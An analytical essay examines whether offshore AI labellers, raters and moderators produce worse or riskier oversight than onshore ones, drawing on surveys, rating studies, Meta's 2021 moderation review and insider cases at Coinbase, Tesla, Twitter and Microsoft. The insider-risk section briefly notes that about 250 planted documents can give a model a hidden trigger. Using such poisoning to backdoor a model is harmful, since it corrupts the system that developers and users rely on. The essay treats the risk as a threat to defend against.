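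People who work such hours very likely make more mistakes, but neither survey measured the accuracy of anyone's labels. WageIndicator's survey covered exhaustion, and the American one covered whether people felt they had enough time, so a developer can't use the answers to work out whether e is 0.05 or 0.2. The job losses may also have made the Kenyan answers gloomier, as WageIndicator acknowledges for its finding that nine in ten were worried about their future.

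AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) draws on confidential testimony and a survey shared in encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups. The report gives no number of respondents, so we can't tell how common their experiences are. Moderators described software that tracks tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed and idle time. Employers use the scores to decide on bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. Some moderators had also spent months on "the bench", the same unpaid wait that Sama's workers face.

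These scores could make the labels worse while appearing to improve them. A former moderator whom AlgorithmWatch calls Vivian said that disagreeing with an automated quality assessment could affect bonuses and job security. Aman, from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to judge posts about the war there. Hate speech was often hard to tell from news reporting, and ambiguous cases lowered his scores and his bonus. Moderators in this position have good reason to guess how the software would judge a post. If many do so, their decisions will agree more closely with the software and with one another, and the software's errors will look like consensus. AlgorithmWatch didn't test whether this happens, but the testimony makes the incentive clear enough.

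Companies also closely track people who train models. A woman whom Arends calls Grace worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at Sama in Nairobi, while Meta's software recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks.

American workers can be benched too. In the US survey, 31% said a company had suspended them at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months and suspected that an automated system had flagged the account by mistake. The legal arrangements differ between Missouri and Nairobi, but workers in both places risk losing income because of a score they don't understand.

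### Spam in Scale AI's rating projects

Some of the bad data came from people who barely tried to do the work. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which helped train Google's AI. Internal documents described large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning that contributors had generated with ChatGPT. The contributors were supposed to be experts, but a former manager of the work queues said nobody checked whether they had the required degrees, and recalled 800 spammers arriving in one team. Many spammers still got paid because there were too few reviewers to catch them.

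A Scale AI spokesperson called the story full of inaccuracies and said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Both accounts could be partly true, since reviewers may have removed a great deal of spam and still missed some. Outsiders can't judge how much spam reached Google's models without knowing what share of the delivered ratings was spam.

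The type of spam matters as much as the amount. People who click at random are right half the time, so if a fifth of ratings are random clicks, e is 0.1, and the reward gap in the earlier example falls from 1.39 to 1.05. If that fifth instead comes from contributors who all secretly use the same chatbot, and it always picks B, A's share is 0.64 and the gap falls to 0.58. The chatbot's answers are also harder to spot than random clicks because they are fluent and agree with one another. Supervisors at Scale AI were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

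The company also filtered workers by location. According to Landymore, memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan, Venezuela and other countries. Such a filter can be crude. Even if 30% of accounts in a blocked country were spammers, compared with 10% elsewhere, the block would remove seven honest workers for every three spammers. Some spammers came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location, while honest workers are less likely to try. When Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, as the journalist Jon Gold reported, some of them had been labelling data for a living.

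Judging each contributor individually is fairer but still difficult. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes exposed company files that marked some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

Most of the failures in Inc.'s account were management failures. Scale AI reportedly accepted people without checking their qualifications, paid them before properly reviewing their work, and hired too few reviewers. A company that did the same in Ohio would attract spammers there too, although lower wages abroad may make a few dollars from fraud more tempting.

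### How much is left for place to explain

Some comparisons favour Americans. Keith and colleagues cite research in which US participants on MTurk passed attention checks more often than participants elsewhere. An attention check is a question that catches people who aren't reading, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. The checks were presumably in English, so they would have tested language as well as care. Even if the American advantage is real, it may have little to do with how well an Indian worker would label a street scene.

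Requiring workers to be in the United States can spoil the data, because it gives people elsewhere a reason to lie about their location and makes it harder for clients to know whose answers they are getting. O'Brochta and Parikh, in *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, studied Indian workers because researchers had traced many strange responses in American surveys to India. They found that dropping the US location requirement and admitting only workers with MTurk's "Master" status encouraged Indians to report their location honestly. This reduced the strange responses among people recorded as American and improved the data, though stricter selection may deserve some of the credit because the two changes were combined.

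For work that needs no local knowledge, working terms probably explain most of the gap in quality that people attribute to place. Because these terms are worse on average in the Global South, a simple comparison of labels from Kenya and the United States would mix the effects of place and working terms. The terms most likely to cause mistakes, such as short deadlines, confusing instructions, weak training and poor checks on workers' qualifications, also occur in the United States. Companies set these terms and could change them without moving the work to another country.

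Higher pay alone does not reliably improve accuracy. Several experiments found that it made no difference, and *Bias in the Loop* found no benefit from bonuses. Pay may help more by keeping people who have learned the job. The median American respondent had been with their current employer for only a year.

The judgement that working terms matter more than place could be wrong. Much of the evidence for it is what workers say about deadlines and training, and people may blame their conditions for mistakes they would have made anyway. Place can also affect quality by shaping working terms, since an employer may find it easier to impose a 53-hour week where labour protection is weak. Raters from different cultures can sincerely disagree about which answer is better, and more training won't necessarily change that.

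Research still lacks an experiment that changes place and working terms separately. A company could give the same labelling tasks to workers in the United States and Kenya who have similar experience and equally good English. In each country, it would randomly assign half of them to a tight deadline and pay per task, and the other half to hourly pay, proper training and permission to skip tasks. It would then compare everyone's labels with answers that experts had agreed on in advance. If the Kenyans and Americans did equally well under the same terms, the result would not support onshoring as a way to get better labels.

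This wouldn't require much data by the industry's standards. The company would need about 3,800 labels from each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 12%. It would need about 31,000 labels in total to detect whether better terms help more in one country than the other by a similar margin. The labels would have to come from hundreds of people, because labels from only ten workers would mostly reflect the habits of those ten.

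Published work often omits details about annotators, which makes it hard to tell whether place or working terms matter more. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The model agreed with a hand-checked sample about as well as human annotators agreed with each other. Papers stated how they recruited annotators for 90% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 19% and language proficiency for 24%, and they often left out pay. In the hand-checked sample of 41 papers, so few gave the annotators' country of origin that the researchers couldn't calculate a stable measure of agreement for it.

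Reporting was worse for studies in which people judge a model's outputs, as raters do, than for studies that create datasets. Reporting improved from 2018 to 2021, then more slowly after a major group of conferences introduced a responsible research checklist in 2022.

Experimenters would also have to verify where their participants were. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found that people with American or European accounts can hire someone elsewhere to do the tasks and split the pay, so a label that a platform records as American may have come from Nairobi.

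## Whether overseers must know the language and setting they judge

A labeller in Nairobi can recognise a cyclist as well as one in Ohio, but may not recognise an American insult. Some researchers and digital rights groups want overseers to be close to the people whose posts and conversations they judge when the work depends on slang, religion or politics. This supports onshoring for a service with users in only one country, but a platform with users in 100 countries would need overseers in, or at least from, many of them. Moving them all to the United States could make its decisions worse.

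Knowing the language and setting might matter because a reviewer who doesn't know a word can't tell whether it is abusive. People in different countries can also understand a post and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Rating experiments mostly measure such disagreement, since participants judge texts they can read. The evidence on misunderstanding comes mainly from content moderators.

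### How much ratings differ between countries

In *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English-language comments from social media. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions and collected at least three ratings from each region for each of 4,554 comments. The majority view sometimes differed between regions. For example, most raters in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian groups found one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural spheres did not.

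But people from the same region barely agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), raters scored 0.09 to 0.14 with others from their own region and 0.09 to 0.11 with raters from elsewhere. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest relative gap, and the Chinese sphere had none. The scores would probably be higher for ordinary comments, because the researchers picked half of the comments from those that earlier raters had disagreed on.

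National differences are somewhat clearer in ratings of chatbot safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 173 raters in the United States and India to judge 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with the usual three to five. The paper mainly analyses a second, all-American set of ratings. The two countries are easier to compare in the work of Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, who reanalysed DICES and seven other datasets with a model that splits each rating into parts:

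rating = overall average + effect of culture + rater's own strictness + severity of the item + remainder

The researchers first fitted the model without the culture term to measure how much raters varied in strictness. They then added the term, which groups countries by how their residents answered the World Values Survey, to see how much of that variation it explained.

One of the datasets was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which collected feedback on chatbots from 1,500 English speakers, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. The table shows the six datasets in which culture had a statistically significant effect, with the number of raters left after exclusions.

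| What people rated | Raters | Variation in strictness that culture explains |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379, born in 10 countries | 18.4% |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 119, in the US and India | 7.6% |
| Offensive comments (D3CODE) | 4,309, in 21 countries | 5.2% |
| Severity of harmful topics | 1,416, in 8 countries | 3.3% |
| Safety of AI-generated images | 636, in the UK and US, born in 50 countries | 2.6% |
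| Their own chatbot conversations (PRISM) | 1,303, born in 69 countries | 1.4% |

Differences between cultures accounted for an average of about 5% of the variation across all eight datasets, so most of it was between people who shared a culture. The 7.6% for the United States and India is still large enough to notice. If the two groups were equally large and strictness followed a bell curve, a random rater from the stricter country would be stricter than a random rater from the other about 66% of the time.

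### Items that only one group finds unsafe

Two countries can be equally strict on average and still object to different things. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked for items that only one cultural group would consider unsafe. For each group, they estimated the probability H that most of its members would call the item unsafe. With two groups, they flagged the item if

S = H₁ × (1 − H₂)

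was above 0.5 in either direction. With more groups, they multiplied by (1 − H) for each additional one. All five raters from a group of more traditional countries, for example, objected to a comment that criticised the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from a more secular group did. H is then about 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so S is 0.98 for the pair.

The method flagged about 10% of items in most of the datasets. In DICES, it flagged 107 conversations that only the Indian raters would call unsafe and 23 that only the American raters would. An all-American panel would therefore have missed nearly five times as many of the other country's objections as an all-Indian panel. This is the best experimental evidence that where a developer hires raters can change what its chatbot learns to avoid.

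The 10% figure is probably too high, because chance can produce such items. If two groups of three raters each decided by tossing coins, the method would flag about 22% of items even though the groups were identical. Real raters don't answer at random, and DICES had far more than three per country, but chance can still flag items on which raters are closely divided. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of flagged items fell to about 3%.

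### Disagreement inside a country

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers to everyday requests. Some answers leaned towards traditional values and others towards secular ones. In every country, people's choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly traditional and another substantial share leaned clearly secular.

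A developer could therefore find much of this variety of opinion among Americans if it recruited them carefully, but it would also have to offer them answers that reflect that variety. When the researchers had language models write sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Someone in India who wants religious comfort after a death can't choose it if all four answers are secular. Asking a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Unless developers do something like this, hiring raters in more countries may add little to what the model learns.

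Users seem to notice when a developer takes their values into account. *PLURAL* (2026) asked participants in India, Brazil and Japan to compare a model trained to do this with an unmodified one, without telling them which was which. They preferred the adapted model 66% of the time overall, with 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could have been due to chance. The researchers also wanted to test the model in Malaysia and Zimbabwe but couldn't find enough participants, a problem that a company trying to hire raters everywhere would also face.

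Even people who work in the same dialect often disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) had three annotators for each of several Arabic dialects decide whether comments were sexist. All the annotators were accurate on clear test cases, but the three judging a comment split 34% of the time. Because this disagreement isn't random error, more ratings wouldn't average it out, and the developer has to decide whose view should count.

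### When a post reaches the wrong reviewer

Software can identify a post as Arabic without identifying the dialect. If it then sends the post to the next free Arabic speaker, a Tunisian may have to judge slang from the Gulf. Moderators for TikTok and Meta described this problem in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), a study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Its researchers interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators in North Africa. One moderator blamed most of the mistakes on reviewers not understanding the language. The interviews show how these errors happen, though they can't establish the error rate.

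Suppose reviewers make mistakes on 5% of posts in their own dialect and 20% of posts in any other. With five equally common dialects and random assignment, four out of five posts go to someone who speaks a different dialect, and the overall error rate is 17%. Software that identified the right dialect 80% of the time and assigned posts accordingly would cut this to 8% without moving any reviewers to another country. The software would make no difference if every reviewer came from Tunisia and spoke the same dialect.

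CDT's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024) reports that vendors in Nairobi hired mostly Kenyans, who then had to judge Kiswahili posts from Tanzania. The word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, according to a passage from the report in Mwanaspoti's *Why Kiswahili content moderation is nightmare for social media giants*. A Kenyan moderator who was unsure could ask the quality analyst, but the analyst was Kenyan too. One former moderator described being told to decide anyway and then losing points when the decision was wrong.

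Reviewers may also hide their uncertainty. In D3CODE, participants could say they didn't understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Since the comments were in English, the African participants are unlikely to have understood more of them. They may have been less willing to admit confusion, and a moderator whose pay depends on accuracy scores has even more reason to guess.

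Some languages get even less attention. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (a group of indigenous languages in South America), using evidence that included interviews and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. The moderators of Tamil posts did not know Tamil and judged machine translations into English. Quechua moderators worked from rules that the company had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and some of the resulting terms for offensive speech made no sense. Some users posted in Quechua because they expected nobody to check it.

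### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

The most detailed review of a language problem inside one company concerns Meta's moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta commissioned the review from the consultancy BSR, which had access to internal data and staff and published its findings in September 2022. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew, even after adjusting for the number of speakers. It listed poor routing of content by dialect as a possible cause that Meta should investigate.

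Other causes had little to do with reviewers' language skills. Meta had an automated classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it caught more Arabic posts. Its rules on dangerous organisations, which partly followed American terrorism law, affected Palestinians more because Hamas governed Gaza. BSR had no data on how often posts in each language actually broke the rules. It is therefore impossible to say how many wrongful removals better routing would have prevented.

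Reviewers' misunderstandings can also affect later decisions when classifiers are trained on their labels. BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because they were trained on labels from reviewers who didn't know the dialect or culture well enough.

The Hebrew reviewers were fluent and very likely to understand the context. But Meta had lost some of its Hebrew-speaking staff and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the crisis. This shortage and the missing classifier left more rule-breaking content online in Hebrew than in Arabic. Local knowledge doesn't help much if too few people who have it are on duty, especially when cases rise tenfold, as they did on peak days.

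Someone with basic local knowledge might easily have caught one of the worst errors. An employee in Meta's outsourcing operation copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. As a result, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results, although many people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve such additions, but this would help only if the approver recognised the name.

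BSR also told Meta to keep improving how it routes posts by dialect. Meta (2025) reported that in November 2024 it launched a system that sends posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. The company expects fewer errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change.

### What European law makes platforms disclose

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language that applies to their service. They must also describe those moderators' qualifications and language skills, and report how accurate their automated moderation is in each language.

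Figures on the number of moderators for each official EU language can expose a platform that has millions of Dutch users and hardly any Dutch-speaking moderators. They wouldn't reveal the problem that moderators described in Tunisia, because Arabic isn't an official EU language and the law doesn't require figures by dialect. A Portuguese-speaking moderator in the figures could be from Lisbon or São Paulo. The accuracy figures also cover only the automated systems, so they can't show whether human reviewers make fewer mistakes on posts from their own country.

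### Meta's move from California to Texas

Companies can also move reviewers within a country to answer complaints about bias. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would move its trust and safety and content moderation teams out of California and base its US content review in Texas. He said this would help build trust among people who worried that the teams were biased.

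The move might reassure conservatives, but it is a crude way to change how reviewers judge posts. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare states, but they found that Americans' values vary so widely that Meta could probably staff an office in either state with people of almost any outlook. How Meta hires and trains reviewers would matter more than where they work.

A change in the number of removals after the move to Texas wouldn't prove that the location made a difference. Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme at the same time, so the same reviewers would have removed different posts even if they had stayed in California. Meta could isolate the effect of location by giving reviewers in both states the same posts and rules. If their decisions matched, the move would have had less effect on moderation than on the company's image.

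### Whether migrants can supply the knowledge at home

An American company can employ Tunisians without having an office in Tunis. If people keep their language and much of their outlook when they move, a company could obey a rule about where reviewers work and still have reviewers who understand foreign posts.

Some of the rating data support this. In PRISM, Saakyan and colleagues found that raters' country of birth predicted their safety ratings slightly better than their country of residence. In a dataset whose raters all lived in Britain or the United States, birthplace also made a difference until the researchers accounted for age, gender and ethnicity. Since birthplace and ethnicity overlap, the statistical model may have been unable to separate their effects. Neither result shows whether an Egyptian in Texas would judge a post as an Egyptian in Cairo would, which is what an employer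 would need to know.

Migrants are probably better at explaining what a post means than at representing current opinion in the country they left. A Tunisian who moved to Michigan last year still understands Tunisian Arabic. But slang can change quickly, as Elswah and colleagues show with Sheng, a variety of Kiswahili popular with young people that constantly gains new words. Users also invent spellings and symbols to get past filters, such as a watermelon emoji for Palestine. Someone who left Nairobi in 2010 would have to follow these changes from abroad.

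Finding enough people is also difficult. A company could easily hire Spanish speakers in Texas, but Quechua has several varieties, some very different from one another, and few speakers outside the Andes. Visas make recruitment harder. Elswah and colleagues report that Kiswahili vendors hired locally mainly to avoid immigration paperwork, even though a digital rights advocate told CDT that Kenya makes it relatively easy to bring in workers from other African countries. Vendors that avoid this paperwork in Kenya are unlikely to bring Kiswahili speakers to Texas.

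A rule that required only physical presence would let a company employ recent migrants, who have the most up-to-date knowledge of their home countries. A citizenship rule would exclude most of them.

AI isn't yet a proven substitute for overseers who know the language and setting. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four fairly small models could predict which items each cultural group would call unsafe. On the D3CODE comments, the models didn't consistently beat a program that called everything unsafe. Newer and larger models may do better. The two models the researchers trained to spot comments likely to divide cultural groups were more useful. A company could use similar models to decide which posts need reviewers from several countries.

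### When local knowledge supports onshoring

The case for onshoring is strong when the users are in one country and the judgement depends on its culture. Kenyan moderators told CDT that they had to judge English-language posts from the United States and Norway. An American reviewer would be more likely to understand an American joke about a local politician, so requiring Meta to review American posts in the United States could improve those decisions. The case is weak for checking computer code, which works the same way everywhere, and for remote assistants, who can learn local road rules in training.

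A rule that applied to all of an American company's moderation would have the opposite effect on foreign posts, because it would send Tanzanian posts to reviewers in Texas, while a rule based on the user's location would keep them with reviewers in Tanzania. The Tanzanian platform JamiiForums already matches reviewers to countries; people from Rwanda, for example, review Rwandan posts. Digital rights activists praised its moderation to CDT, but it has only about three million users and relies heavily on human reviewers, so a much larger platform might find this too expensive.

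A platform can use reviewers' local knowledge without having them enforce local norms. TikTok tailors some of its rules to each region, and one moderator of Arabic videos described measuring visible cleavage in centimetres to decide whether a video could stay up. Elswah and colleagues warn that such tailoring can suppress speech about women's rights, politics or LGBTQ people. A platform could instead ask a Tanzanian reviewer what *shoga* means in a post, then apply the same harassment rule it uses elsewhere. Local knowledge can also protect speech. A JamiiForums team member said that knowing the context helps the platform recognise why officials want a post removed and refuse the request.

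Chatbots are harder to divide by country, because developers often train one model for users everywhere. If 90% of the model's raters are American, Indian raters' objections will usually be outvoted. If the United States and India each required raters to work inside the country, the developer would have to train a separate model for each country or combine the two sets of ratings. Combining them would require deciding how much weight to give each country's objections, which can't be determined by a rule about where raters work.

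## Whether overseers abroad pose a greater insider risk

Overseers who judge accurately can still leak, sell or sabotage what they work on. Markey raised this danger in his letter to Waymo, whose assistants in the Philippines may receive video of American passengers and passers-by. Assistants in Michigan see the same kind of video, so requiring assistants to work in the United States would reduce this risk only if people abroad are more likely to misuse the video or are harder to catch and punish.

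### The parts of insider risk

| Part of the risk | Effect of place | Effect of pay and terms | Effect of system design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person can reach | Little | Little | Large, because the company decides what each screen shows |
| Motive or pressure | Governments can lean on people within their borders | Low pay makes bribes more tempting | Dull or lonely work may encourage sharing |
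| Chance of detection | Inspectors can visit more easily at home | Colleagues report more if complaining is safe | Access logs work the same way everywhere |
| What follows | Police and courts may need foreign help | People with good jobs have more to lose | Logs provide evidence |

An overseer's location matters most for how governments can pressure them and what the police can do after an insider does harm. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China that the Chinese Communist Party had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to move to China. He cited the Thousand Talents recruitment programme and Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make Chinese people living abroad return. Fox Hunt also shows that this pressure can cross borders, so a labeller in Ohio with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than one in Nairobi with no ties to China.

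One person may be able to sabotage a model. Lohn mentions studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, an input that makes the model misbehave. Someone who writes ten example answers a day would produce 250 in five working weeks. An ordinary labeller might still fail, because the developer may check or discard much of what any one person writes. But a company can't assume it is safe because most of its staff are honest.

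### Coinbase's support agents in India

In the best-documented case abroad, customer support agents for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase took bribes. They worked for the kind of outsourcing firm that also employs moderators and labellers, though they didn't oversee AI themselves. Like many labellers, they needed to see private data to do their jobs.

In a May 2025 filing with a US financial regulator, Coinbase (2025) disclosed that someone had paid several support workers outside the United States to collect customers' data. The workers took names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. They couldn't access passwords or customers' money, but criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them funds.

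The breach affected 69,461 people, according to a notice to Maine's attorney general that the writer Molly White posted. Coinbase first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. It paid $311.2 million in 2025 for reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to the annual filing in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That is about $4,480 per affected person, although many probably lost nothing.

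Coinbase's security chief told Fortune (2025) that all the compromised agents worked in India. In *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, Weiss and Roberts (2025) traced the breach to the Indore centre of TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing firm. TaskUs replied that it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information. It believed a wider criminal campaign, which also hit other providers, had recruited them. TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore, so if only two of them were guilty, 224 innocent people lost their jobs.

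Coinbase customers who are suing TaskUs dispute the firm's account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*, they allege that one employee brought supervisors and team leaders into the scheme, and that TaskUs fired its own investigators to cover up the scheme's extent. TaskUs called the negligence claims in an earlier lawsuit meritless.

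Pay was probably part of the motive. TaskUs workers in India earn $500 to $700 a month, according to Weiss and Roberts' source. The lawsuit alleges that the employee photographed up to 200 records a day and sold them for $200 each. Someone who cared only about money would accept a total bribe B if

B > q × L

where q is the chance of getting caught and L is what the person would then lose. Suppose q is 50% and L is a year's wages. An agent on $600 a month would need more than $3,600, or 18 records. At the average American call-centre salary of $66,809, the figure rises to about $33,400, or 167 records, which is still less than a day's work at the alleged pace.

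The threat of prison increases L, and most people would refuse a bribe anyway. But if these figures are even roughly right, showing agents only the accounts of customers who had just asked for help would have protected Coinbase more than paying American wages. Banning phones from the work floor, as Waymo does, would also have made it harder to photograph records.

Distance didn't stop Coinbase from catching staff abroad who opened data without a business reason. Its security monitoring had detected them in the months before the blackmail email of 11 May 2025, and the company had fired them. It concluded that these incidents were part of one campaign only after the email arrived.

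Some of the people behind the bribes may have lived much closer to Coinbase's customers than the agents did. Weiss and Roberts found clues that a loose network of young English-speaking hackers was involved, and a person familiar with the case said the callers who deceived customers had North American accents.

Working in India didn't put the agents out of reach of the law either. Coinbase told customers it had referred the case to American and international agencies. The lawsuit mentions an arrest in January 2025, and Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports that Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent that December. TaskUs also has to answer in an American court. The judge overseeing the customers' cases in New York expects it to be a "major participant", according to Law360's *Estrada v. TaskUs, Inc* (2025).

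Coinbase responded partly by opening a support centre in the United States, which suggests that it thought location mattered. It also tightened its controls, so a drop in bribery wouldn't show which change had worked.

### Private pictures from Roombas and Teslas

Labellers also leak things without being paid to. In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled pictures that test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had taken inside people's homes. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), the workers posted at least 15 of the images in online groups where they discussed work. One showed a woman on the toilet and another a child.

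The vacuum's maker, iRobot, had sent the images to Scale AI, which hired the workers. iRobot ended the contract after the magazine asked about the leak. It stressed that the images came from paid testers and employees who had signed consent forms, not from customers. In the forms, iRobot promised to vet its suppliers and bind them to strict confidentiality. But the copies that testers shared never explicitly said that other people would look at their pictures. They included a warning to participants outside the United States that their data might go to a country with weaker protection, but no such warning for Americans.

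iRobot told the people in the 15 images about the leak. When asked, it didn't describe any new safeguards, according to Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*.

Labellers employed by Tesla in California did something very similar. In *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, 2023), nine former employees said that groups of staff had shared customers' footage over the company's messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The footage included a naked man approaching a car and a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal the owner's address.

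People shared partly to relieve boredom, and it could also make them popular. One former labeller recalled that people who rose to lead positions were often known for their funny posts. Managers sometimes cracked down on sharing in public channels, but it continued in private chats.

Tesla previously used about 400 labellers in Nairobi through the organisation now called Sama, according to The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023). Tesla was unhappy with the quality of their work and built its own labelling team, initially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Employing labellers in the United States under Tesla's own managers didn't keep customers' footage private.

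The Tesla images apparently stayed inside the company, whereas the Roomba images reached Facebook. The difference may be due to the workers' employment terms as much as their location. Tesla's labellers had colleagues and an internal chat system, while the Venezuelans were gig workers who had to find one another online. In both cases, the companies could have made the leaks less harmful by blurring faces and hiding locations when the task didn't require those details.

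American law gave Tesla's customers clear ways to respond. Mollman (2023), *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*, describes a proposed class action that one owner filed the day after the report. A week later, two senators demanded to know whether executives had been aware of the sharing, in Markey and Blumenthal (2023), *Letter to Tesla on Vehicle Camera Recordings from Senators Markey and Blumenthal*. But customers could have sued Tesla, and senators could have questioned it, even if the labellers had been in Nairobi. Having them in California helped mainly because a court could more easily make them testify.

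### Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter

A foreign government can also recruit people who work in the United States. In August 2022, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager of Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi government, and had received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

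US prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, whom they accuse of accessing the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He flew to Saudi Arabia soon after the company confronted him, and he has never stood trial in the United States.

Neither man was an overseer, but both had the kind of access that a moderator might have. Abouammo's conviction is good evidence that jurisdiction matters once investigators identify an insider. Alzabarah's escape shows that employing someone in San Francisco provides this advantage only while the person stays in the country. Saudi Arabia was able to recruit both men even though they worked in the United States, and Abouammo took the money despite earning an American salary at Twitter.

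### Why a list of cases gives no rate

These cases can't show whether overseers abroad are more dangerous, because nobody has published how many people had similar access or how much misuse went unnoticed. If K cases become public in a year, n people have access, and a fraction d of cases comes to light, the true yearly rate per person is

r = K / (n × d)

Suppose two leaks become public in the United States and two abroad. If 10,000 people have access in the United States and half of all leaks there become public, the true rate is 4 leaks per 10,000 people. If 40,000 people have access abroad and only a tenth of leaks there become public, the rate is 5 per 10,000. If a quarter become public instead, the rate abroad is 2 per 10,000, and the workers there look safer than those in the United States.

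The detection rates are unknown, and each case came to light in a different way. Coinbase received a blackmail demand and had to inform its investors. Someone passed the Roomba screenshots to a magazine. Stecklow and colleagues contacted more than 300 former Tesla employees, but only about a dozen answered questions. Some of those contacted had seen footage shared only for legitimate work, and the reporters couldn't determine how widespread the sharing was.

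A clean record in a small workforce is also weak evidence of low risk. If none of Waymo's roughly 150 workers in the Philippines misused any video in two years, that would be 300 person-years without misuse. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1% per worker per year, at 95% confidence. Among 150 workers, that would mean one or two incidents a year.

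Companies could make the comparison possible by reporting, for each site, the number of confirmed cases of misuse and the number of people with access. They would also need to say how they looked for misuse, because better monitoring will uncover more cases.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Defense Department. The department allowed only US citizens and permanent residents to access its sensitive data. To satisfy this rule, Microsoft had the engineers in China do the skilled work and had "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, enter the changes.

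An engineer would describe a repair and supply the commands, and an escort would enter them into the system. The escort was supposed to notice anything harmful, but many escorts knew far less about the software than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience, in jobs that paid little more than the minimum wage. An escort who couldn't read the code could stop an obvious request for secret files, but would probably miss a few malicious lines in a long repair script.

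Microsoft said it trained its escorts and had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. ProPublica didn't report that any of the engineers had sabotaged the systems. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud work, and the department later ordered an outside audit.

The escorts had the right citizenship, clearance and location, which gave some protection because American investigators could question them and revoke their clearances. But their job was to judge code, and none of those qualifications shows that someone can do that. The same problem could arise under a location rule for AI overseers if a company had an American approve advice from a more experienced assistant abroad. A regulator could guard against this by testing whether the approver can spot planted mistakes.

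Replacing the escorts with American engineers would address both problems, although it would cost more. The extra cost seems easy to justify for defence systems, but it is harder to justify for a person who checks whether a robotaxi's back seat is clean.

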